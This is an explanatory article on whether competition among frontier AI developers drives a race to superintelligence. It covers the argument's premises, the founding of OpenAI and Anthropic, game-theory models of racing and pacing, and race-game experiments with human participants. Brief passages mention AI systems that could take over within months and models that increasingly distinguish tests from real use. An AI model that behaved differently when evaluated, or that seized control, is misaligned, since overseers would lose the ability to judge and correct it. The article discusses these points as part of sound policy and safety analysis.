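# Competition among frontier AI developers and the argument that it leads to a race to superintelligence

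## The race argument, its premises and its terms

A handful of companies, called *frontier developers*, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, researchers, computer chips and investors' money. For more than a decade, some researchers and some of the people who run the companies have feared that this competition will lead to *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain, before anyone knows how to make it safe. The race argument is the chain of reasoning behind this fear.

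Developers are in a race, in this sense, when each goes faster or takes more risk because its rivals do. Companies can work hard on similar products without racing. OpenAI, for example, might build quickly because AI is useful and sells well, in which case it would behave much the same without rivals.

### The premises, and what falls with each

The argument has five premises:

1. Human-level AI, meaning AI that does nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people, is near.
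2. Human-level AI leads on to superintelligence.
3. Whoever arrives first wins a very large prize.
4. No developer can safely slow down alone.
5. Racing therefore cuts safety.

Together they yield the conclusion that competition will carry developers to superintelligence before anyone can make it safe.

Many people now think human-level AI is near. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts think even superintelligence could arrive in 2027. If human-level AI is instead decades away, the companies may still race and ship careless products, but safety research has time to catch up, so it no longer follows that superintelligence will arrive before that research is ready.

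Human-level AI might also arrive and then improve only slowly, in which case the race would end at machines that can do most desk work. Any danger would come from the number of such systems and the people using them, not from a mind far above ours. Whether AI would improve this slowly is disputed. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) recounts the writer Ramez Naam's argument, made that September, that no runaway growth in machine intelligence is imminent.

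The prize is what makes this contest stranger than the one between carmakers. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, trace the reasoning. Once AI does the research that improves AI, a small lead compounds, because the leader's better systems also do better research. The leader then turns the gap into weapons and defences that nobody else can match, a position known as a *decisive strategic advantage*. If followers can in fact catch up within months, first place is worth some market share and the reason to gamble on a disaster goes away. (Or it ought to. A developer that wrongly believes in the prize will race for it just as hard.)

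In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The word "safely" in the premise covers two separate fears. A company that slows down may lose its customers and funding, or it may keep both but a less careful rival may reach superintelligence first. If neither fear is justified, any one company could stop racing, and the outcome no longer looks inevitable. The premise is about slowing down alone, so all five premises could be true and a joint slowdown could still work.

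The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that competitors trying to be first may accept more existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its whole future. How much more is unclear, because a developer that wins with an unsafe system suffers the disaster too and so has some reason to be careful. The organiser of a reading group on Bostrom's work concluded in *Superintelligence 28* that in many game-theoretic models, rivalry produces less safety than one would want but more than the bare minimum. In the same post, the policy researcher Miles Brundage suggested that safety and capability might support each other, for instance if customers prefer to buy from careful firms. If that effect were strong enough, rivals would reach superintelligence quickly and no less safely than a single unhurried developer.

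The argument also depends heavily on an assumption missing from the list, namely that making superintelligence safe takes longer than building it. Amadori and colleagues find that two camps largely agree on the pace and scale of AI progress but disagree about whether anyone will control superintelligence. One camp expects whoever builds it to control it, and so wants the right people to be first. The other sees no value in being first because it expects nobody to have control.

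### Human-level AI, superintelligence and the loop between them

The industry usually calls human-level AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but each company has its own definition. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects several. OpenAI defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind defines it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", while Microsoft describes a common view that AGI must match people at all tasks. A model that matched skilled people at every task but outperformed them at none would meet Google DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's.

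Leaked documents show that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a threshold of $100 billion in profits before OpenAI could declare AGI. That declaration would cut Microsoft off from the resulting technology. Fletcher and Khan observe that such a clause may reward delay and vagueness even when the technical facts stay the same. A company's announcement that it has or hasn't reached AGI is therefore weak evidence of whether it has.

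People also differ on how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligent. Amadori and colleagues report that some experts use "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in all domains, while others mean AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

*Recursive self-improvement* is the proposed route from human-level AI to superintelligence: a loop in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, expressed the speed of the process as a ratio:

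rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While humans do the research, optimisation power grows about as fast as companies can hire people and buy computers. Once the AI does the research, optimisation power rises with the AI's ability. Ability then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but by the same amount each year if recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability. Brundage pointed out that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on recalcitrance being low, which Brundage thought possible but not obvious.

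The phrase covers very different degrees of automation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes the loop is "starting to happen" across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he attributed a sharp acceleration since that summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. A runaway requires AI to do most or all of the research, so that human researchers no longer set the pace.

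### Three contests under one name

The term "the AI race" lumps together contests with different prizes. The most visible is for customers and investors. It has no end point, and a latecomer can do well in it. For example, Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, eight years after OpenAI was founded, and it reached a valuation of about $97 billion, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

Another contest is to be first to reach a technical milestone, which might be a system able to take over AI research or a superintelligence. This is the only contest in which it makes sense to speak of winning outright, and the premise of a very large prize is mostly about it.

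Governments, especially those of the United States and China, compete for military and political power. RAND, an American policy research institute, published a paper in 2026 on how the US should secure its geopolitical advantage "on an uncertain path to superintelligence". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its main advice as keeping options open, since nobody knows how the next phase will go.

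These contests intensify one another, and OpenAI's founders moved from one to another in their early discussions. In July 2017 Musk sent two of his co-founders a news article about China's AI ambitions and suggested it was perhaps another reason to change course. Greg Brockman replied with a three-stage plan: a research non-profit until the end of that year, a for-profit company with its own hardware from 2018, and then a "government project", with question marks in place of a date.

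Evidence about one contest is weak evidence about the others. A price war between chatbot companies does not show that anyone is taking risks to reach superintelligence, and the top score on a coding test does not give a government power over other countries. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities a lead in AI would cover, how large it would be, how long it would last, and by what steps a slightly better model would result in military domination.

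### From Good's machine to xAI

The British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His scenario involves no competition. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from this passage and notes that many people have since questioned it.

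The Oxford Martin School's page for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) summarises the book mainly through a comparison with gorillas. Their fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and ours could come to depend on machines in the same way. The book's chapter on collaboration centres on a "race dynamic", in which several projects are close to success and the first to finish will gain a great deal, so all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning.

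By then DeepMind was the one serious contender. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded it in London in 2010, and Google had bought it early in 2014. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Litigation later made the email public. Altman and Musk launched OpenAI as a non-profit that December.

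Musk gave a more personal account when he testified against OpenAI in 2026. He had argued with Google's co-founder Larry Page about the dangers of AI, and he said Page accused him of favouring humans over digital life. He told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

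OpenAI was competing with DeepMind before it had built anything. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to the new staff, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

The founders began to distrust each other. By 2017 they had concluded that a non-profit could not raise enough money, and Musk wanted majority control of a for-profit successor. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, reminded him that they all feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and said it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. Altman testified in 2026 that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*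 (2026). In January 2018 Musk said OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied the same day, urging more safety work because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Musk left the board soon afterwards.

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. He later described a dilemma in which not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic would therefore compete and try to make safety one of the things companies compete on, a "race to the top" rather than a "race to the bottom". Amodei does not mention OpenAI in that passage, though starting a company to show that careful development is possible implies some doubt about existing companies.

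Musk founded xAI and in 2024 sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. In a message to Altman that became evidence, he apologised for being hurtful but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow down a rival. The jury rejected it in May 2026 because Musk had filed too late, and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

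No court has settled whose version is right. The emails need some care, since the parties to a bitter dispute released them and the writers were often recruiting or bargaining at the time. But they wrote in private, years before the lawsuit. The messages show that the founders already believed that the prize was very large and that holding back was futile, at a time when Sutskever was telling Musk that they lacked the key ideas for building AGI. They don't show whether those beliefs were correct.

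### Four positions

People draw very different conclusions from all this.

- The race ends in catastrophe. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.
- It must be won. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" and that the free world has to have it.
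- It can be paced. Amodei proposes to slow the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Altman and Musk backed his call, as AFP reported in Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.
- It has no finish line. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology that will spread gradually, as electricity did, so that building a given model first settles little.

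One person can hold more than one of these. Amadori and colleagues also quote Amodei on how democracies might turn a temporary lead in AI into a "durable advantage".

### Kinds of evidence

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma": AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks comes in slowly, so policymakers must either act on little evidence or wait and stay exposed. The evidence on the race argument is similarly uneven. Researchers can use a formal model to prove that certain prizes and risks lead to racing, but not that real companies face them. In experiments, they can add or remove a rival and watch what changes, though the stakes are small and every player knows the rules. Company records come from the real contest but seldom show how a developer would have behaved without rivals, which is the comparison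 that the definition of a race depends on. Historical arms races had real stakes and known endings, but there are few of them and they involved different technologies. The evidence on how near the technology is has limits too. Fletcher and Khan treat good test results as necessary but insufficient evidence of AGI, because a system can be superhuman on well-defined tasks and brittle outside them. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Studies of scale and data can establish a trend, but not how long it will last. Measurements of AI-assisted research bear most directly on the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but a large gain on one task may speed up the whole process only a little if other steps remain slow. Forecasts pool informed judgements, but the forecasters have mostly read the same results. Data on AI use show how quickly people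 adopt existing systems, and it is unclear how far that pace would hold for a system that could manage its own adoption.

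## Game-theory models of when firms race and when they hold back

A formal model of a race starts with assumptions about what the firms want, know and can do. Modelers then work out the *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no firm would gain by changing only its own. The results show what would have to be true of real companies for racing to be their best choice.

### One race, one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model that many later ones extend or dispute. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its safety level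 is the probability that the project succeeds. If the winner's safety level is 0.3, the project has a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the team's *enmity* towards that rival. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at enmity 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

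Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. How careful can the leader afford to be? If it chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s minus the leader's lead in capability. Winning like that is worth at most s − lead to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − enmity) × s. So the runner-up stays behind as long as

s − lead ≤ (1 − enmity) × s

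which rearranges to s ≤ lead ÷ enmity. If the leader were any more careful than this, the runner-up would overtake it. If it were less careful it would still win, but with more danger and nothing to show for it. Hence

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity drops to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

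The leader in this model cuts corners because a rival is close behind, not because it is reckless. The model makes disaster almost certain when developers are nearly tied, which gives some support to people who want one careful developer far ahead of the rest.

Adding teams tends to shrink the gap at the top. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more and corner-cutting less. As long as the maximum is no greater than the enmity, the average risk is

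1 − maximum capability ÷ (enmity × (number of teams + 1)).

With both parameters set to 1, the risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. At an enmity of 0.5, the formula has an extra term, and the risk is 42% for two teams and 67% for five.

Their odder result is that knowledge makes things worse. Here are the risks that their formulas give when the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
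|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has the same chance of winning as the others. Cutting safety precautions raises that chance only slightly and makes its own victory more dangerous, so it has less reason to take the risk. If teams know their own capability, the weak ones cut precautions. If they also know their rivals' capabilities, a leader with a close rival has to do the same.

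Both results have exceptions. Full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. Extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team rarely wins in a large field.

Enmity is the easiest of these quantities to change on purpose. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, consider a contract under which the winner gives part of any enormous profits to good causes. This makes losing less bad, because the losers also value those causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the firms consider the donation 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity falls to 0.625 of what it was, and the 70% risk in the example above becomes 52%. Bova and colleagues find that firms benefit most from signing when the race is most dangerous,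 provided that the contract takes effect only once everyone has signed. Enforcement is the obvious weakness, since a company that had just built transformative AI might be able to ignore the contract.

### Racing at a loss

In the 2016 model, a team can always make itself perfectly safe by accepting a lower score. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead assume that safety requires resources, so each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total budget is spread over more firms, they spend more of it on speed, and "doom" becomes more likely when human-level AI arrives.

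They also find that a firm expects to gain from the arrival of human-level AI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms expect to lose but race anyway. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work.

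In this model, an executive could sincerely warn that AI could kill everyone and still spend billions building it, because of pressure from rivals. The same executive could also sincerely want rules that bind the whole industry, since a common limit would remove that pressure. Building AI while warning about it is therefore not proof of hypocrisy or salesmanship. The model doesn't establish that any particular executive is sincere.

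The same critical number of firms matters for policies that restrict computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings human-level AI sooner, but it increases the danger only when there are many firms, because with few firms enough of the extra money goes to safety to reduce the danger. A limit on resources could therefore increase the danger if two or three developers dominate.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which is mainly about states, goes further and concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone. A player deciding when to deploy compares its payoff from going first with its payoff from not going first. The shared catastrophe appears in every player's payoffs and cancels out of the comparison. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion holds only if a player's own restraint does not reduce the danger. If slowing down makes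 a disaster less likely, the two options carry different amounts of danger and the catastrophe no longer cancels out.

### Two firms that can slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model a race with no finish line. Two firms can change speed whenever they like, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A *safety threshold* rises at a steady rate g, which is slower than full speed. One can think of the threshold as the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can currently handle.

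No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a shared *hazard*, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. The hazard may grow as the leader gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does. Because α is larger than β, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β when both advance at full speed. Each firm discounts future profits at rate r.

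Start with two level firms exactly at the threshold. If both pace themselves to it forever, they run no risk and their profits grow at g(α − β). For every unit of current profit, the future is worth

value of pacing = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, but the hazard works like an additional discount rate because the firms may not survive to collect. With a constant hazard λ,

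value of racing = 1 ÷ (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), meaning that the hazard is at least as large as the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down together.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½. Pacing is then worth 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.40. The hazard rate in their model rises during the race, so they summarise it with an *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would give racing the same value. In the example this is 0.9, so racing is worth 1 ÷ 2.9, or about 0.345. Both firms would be better off pacing, as they would be at any effective hazard above 0.5.

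But racing can still be an equilibrium. If the rival is going to race whatever happens, a firm that slows down gives up its own growth and gets no relief from the rival's. The price of restraint is now (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. That leaves three regions:

| Effective hazard | In the example | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
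| Between the two cut-offs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

In the middle region, whether a firm races depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm with a small lead that waits at the threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Waiting lowers its payoff by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make racing the better response.

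In the middle region, the race argument is right that neither firm can slow down alone, but its gloomy conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. If each firm expects the other to hold back, each does better by holding back too, and no government has to enforce it. Some executives talk as though they were in this region. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Experiments would have to show whether real players reach the better of the two equilibria.

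The low end of the scale is worrying because a real but modest danger restrains neither firm. Each can do better by racing than it would under permanent pacing, whatever its rival does. The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard. If they estimated it at 0.4 when it was really 0.9, they would race into a danger that both would have preferred to avoid. Experts disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is, so such a mistake may matter more than the exact cut-offs.

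The firms' starting point also matters. If the leading system is already far above the threshold, safety needs a long pause to catch up, and the system stays dangerous throughout. The leader then prefers to keep going. This result is awkward for anyone who thinks capability is already far ahead of safety, because the leader loses its private incentive to pause when a pause seems most urgent.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as full-speed development. The firms in the model care only about their lost profits, and owners who also cared about other people's deaths would hold back more readily.

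In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh's companion model from July, stopping is permanent. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, though they may go further than a monopolist would. If firms learn of a stop only after a long enough delay, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop, endless racing is the only equilibrium, even if neither firm is actually that type.

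### How much faster, and for which reason

Unlike these models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, attempts to give calendar dates. The paper follows three labs through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

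The racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule, which sets one research share for every lab so as to maximise their joint payoff, stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 5.8%. (A figure of 4.1% also appears in the paper. It applies when every lab under the common rule also spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%.)

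The common rule allows 0.06% of computing power for capability research, which is nearly a halt. Progress continues only because the labs' total computing power doubles every six months. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than a year, the best outcome is a 30-month takeoff with a 47% risk. That is still a large improvement, and it is easier to imagine anyone agreeing to such a rule.

The racing figures, however, are inputs to the model, not findings. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the labs would choose it. So the model can't show that real labs would go this fast. It is better read as showing what would have to be driving them if they did.

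To answer it, Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the reduction has to be only 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate. A racing lab demands about 8.3 points, for these reasons:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, as before.
- Another 0.5 comes from what Gan calls the *hazard externality*. With three labs, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.
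- The contest for the prize supplies the remaining 7.5. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, and the prize is half of the industry's final value.

The share of the added risk due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first cuts the risk to 33%, which leaves only 39% of the gap due to the contest. The contest's average share across the two orders is about 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger in effect gives three times the weight to every private gain from speed.

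The contest's average share also depends on the assumed danger, falling to 44% if racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though those aren't estimates for a takeoff at full speed. If the risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest fits the assumed share of computing power spent on research, because the labs would put more than half their computing power into research even with no contest.

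Adding labs raises the risk in Gan's model too. Two labs would race less intensely, with a 53% risk, while four or five would push research to the maximum, with an 81% risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues get a similar result from a different set-up. They divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while each additional lab in Gan's model brings its own resources. This agreement makes the result about crowded industries more believable than either model would alone.

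The models agree less about how rivals respond when one firm holds back. According to UChicago Harris, rivals in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues should slow down when one company can convincingly commit to being careful. In Gan's calibration, when one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, only 27% of the improvement that the rule achieves when it binds everyone. If one lab cuts back only slightly, Gan finds that rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps regardless and speed up when it is small, and his baseline is exactly on the boundary between the two.

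Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed. The accord doesn't slow the race, because every lab still has as much to gain from going faster, but it might make racing safer. If audits raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would respond by raising their research share to 75%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the safety gain.

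Gan argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would also fail, because each lab would profit by breaking it. The labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it, so none can respond to a broken promise. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion for the middle range of hazards, because the firms in their model watch each other and can retaliate by racing. Real companies do revise their plans when a rival releases something, which supports the more hopeful model, but its case is weakened by the fact that they can't see each other's unreleased systems.

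### When careless firms lose customers

Miles Brundage's suggestion that customers might prefer careful firms also has a formal version. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several competing businesses that build on it. Its example is travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking loses its agency money and damages its reputation, and the agency can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training.

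Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than they would if they could agree on a level together, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly at its rivals' expense. The same incentive to take business from rivals drives Gan's labs to race, since a lab wins the prize through speed, whereas an agency wins sales through safety.

How reassuring this is depends on the danger. Tsoy models ordinary errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes. A customer can drop a travel agency after a bad answer but can't switch suppliers after a disaster that ends the industry. The main version of the model also has only one provider, so it doesn't include a race between frontier developers. That provider may spend too little on safety because it must bargain over its fees and so receives only part of the benefit. Fierce competition can reduce total safety spending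 by cutting the profits that fund it.

The market probably encourages frontier developers to work on failures that customers notice, such as rude or unreliable chatbots. It gives them much less reason to work on a failure that would happen only once.

### Whether firms should see each other's progress

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about rivals raises the risk. Fudenberg and Koh, in their September paper, found that hiding capability makes restraint harder. These findings suggest opposite answers to whether firms should have to disclose their capabilities.

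The 2026 argument assumes that a company's internal model stays secret for some time before release. A firm that breaks an agreed pace can race unnoticed throughout that lag and build a lead, which it keeps after its rival finds out and starts racing too. With the numbers used earlier and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40, while cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and 0.417 if it never notices. Pacing is therefore stable for short lags but not for lags longer than about 0.61 time units. (The units are arbitrary, so this doesn't translate into months.) Pacing survives any lag when the danger is above the upper cut-off, and fails even with no lag when the danger is below the lower one.

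Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outsiders watch their internal progress. They mention "embedded evaluators" from an organisation such as METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

In the 2016 model none of this can happen. Each team's capability is fixed when the race begins, so learning a rival's capability lets a team judge how close the race is, but not how the rival is behaving. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't punish a rival for speeding up or reward it for slowing down, and one team always builds the AI. A close rival therefore only gives a team more reason to cut corners on safety. In the 2026 model neither firm wins for good, both can keep earning while they hold back, and each can respond to what it learns about the other. Information helps them hold back because it makes the threat of a renewed race believable.

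Even within a one-shot race, the result depends on Armstrong and colleagues' strong assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its model concerns two states but keeps the same scores, safety levels and enmity. It adds a parameter, *decisiveness*, which sets how strongly a lead in score affects the chance of winning.

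Revealing both sides' capabilities now makes rivals compete less if they are far apart but cut safety sharply if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the harm outweighs the benefit only when small leads strongly affect who wins. In the case they plot, the threshold is a decisiveness of 6, at which a lead of 0.1 in score gives about a 65% chance of victory. Below that threshold, luck matters more, and it is safer for both sides to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but a frontier developer can hardly avoid knowing something about its own models.

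So the 2016 warning applies best to a short final sprint for a decisive prize, when companies have no time to react, and the case for openness to a long contest in which they can adjust to one another. How suddenly a developer expects superintelligence to arrive should therefore affect its view of disclosure.

When stopping is permanent, a partial improvement in firms' ability to monitor each other could be worse than none. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting to see its rival stop before stopping itself. If the firms only half trust each other, a moderate improvement in monitoring can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately. Fudenberg and Koh find that further improvement restores that equilibrium, once a firm that stops can count on its rival to respond quickly.

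Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every lab immediately publishes its capability findings, not just how well its research is going. All labs then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and there is no contest. Each lab's research also moves everyone's frontier, so each lab takes account of all the danger it adds. The labs therefore slow to the pace that the common rule would set, even without the rule.

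Real publication would fall well short of this. A lab can keep a head start by publishing months late, and it can withhold its best findings. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan's model leaves out. It is a little odd that open publication slows research here, since many of its supporters hope it will speed research up.

An embedded evaluator could avoid some of these problems, depending on what it reported. With detailed capability scores, rivals could catch cheating, but a runner-up could also see exactly how close it was to the leader. Reporting only whether each company was keeping to the agreed pace would preserve most of the deterrent and reveal much less about the companies' relative positions.

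## Experiments in which people and AI models play a development race

In many game-theory models, whether a firm races depends on what it expects its rival to do. Mathematics alone cannot determine what people actually expect or whether they find their best move, so researchers have put people, and more recently AI models, into simplified races and recorded their choices.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game on which both 2026 experiments are based. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) set out its rules. In each round, a developer chooses Safe, which costs money and moves it forward one step, or Unsafe, which is free and moves it further. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a developer that has chosen Unsafe may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

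Suppose Unsafe is 1.5 times as fast and the prize is far larger than anything earned along the way. Two Unsafe developers collect 1.5 times as much per unit of time as two Safe ones, provided they avoid disaster. Playing Safe is therefore better for both when

1.5 × (1 − risk of disaster) < 1,

which means a risk above 33%. Yet Unsafe tends to spread among developers who imitate success until the risk reaches about 78%, because an Unsafe developer paired with a Safe one takes the whole prize. Between those two levels, everyone would do better if everyone played Safe, and most end up playing Unsafe. If the prize is very distant and the risk is low, the problem is reversed, and developers tend to be more careful than is good for them.

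### Racing for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the game into an experiment on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They analysed data from 338 participants, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

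Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in every round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The player ahead at the end won a much larger prize of 100 points, worth £2, which was split if the players tied. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

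| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always play Safe | Expected points each if both always play Unsafe | How often participants chose Unsafe after round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

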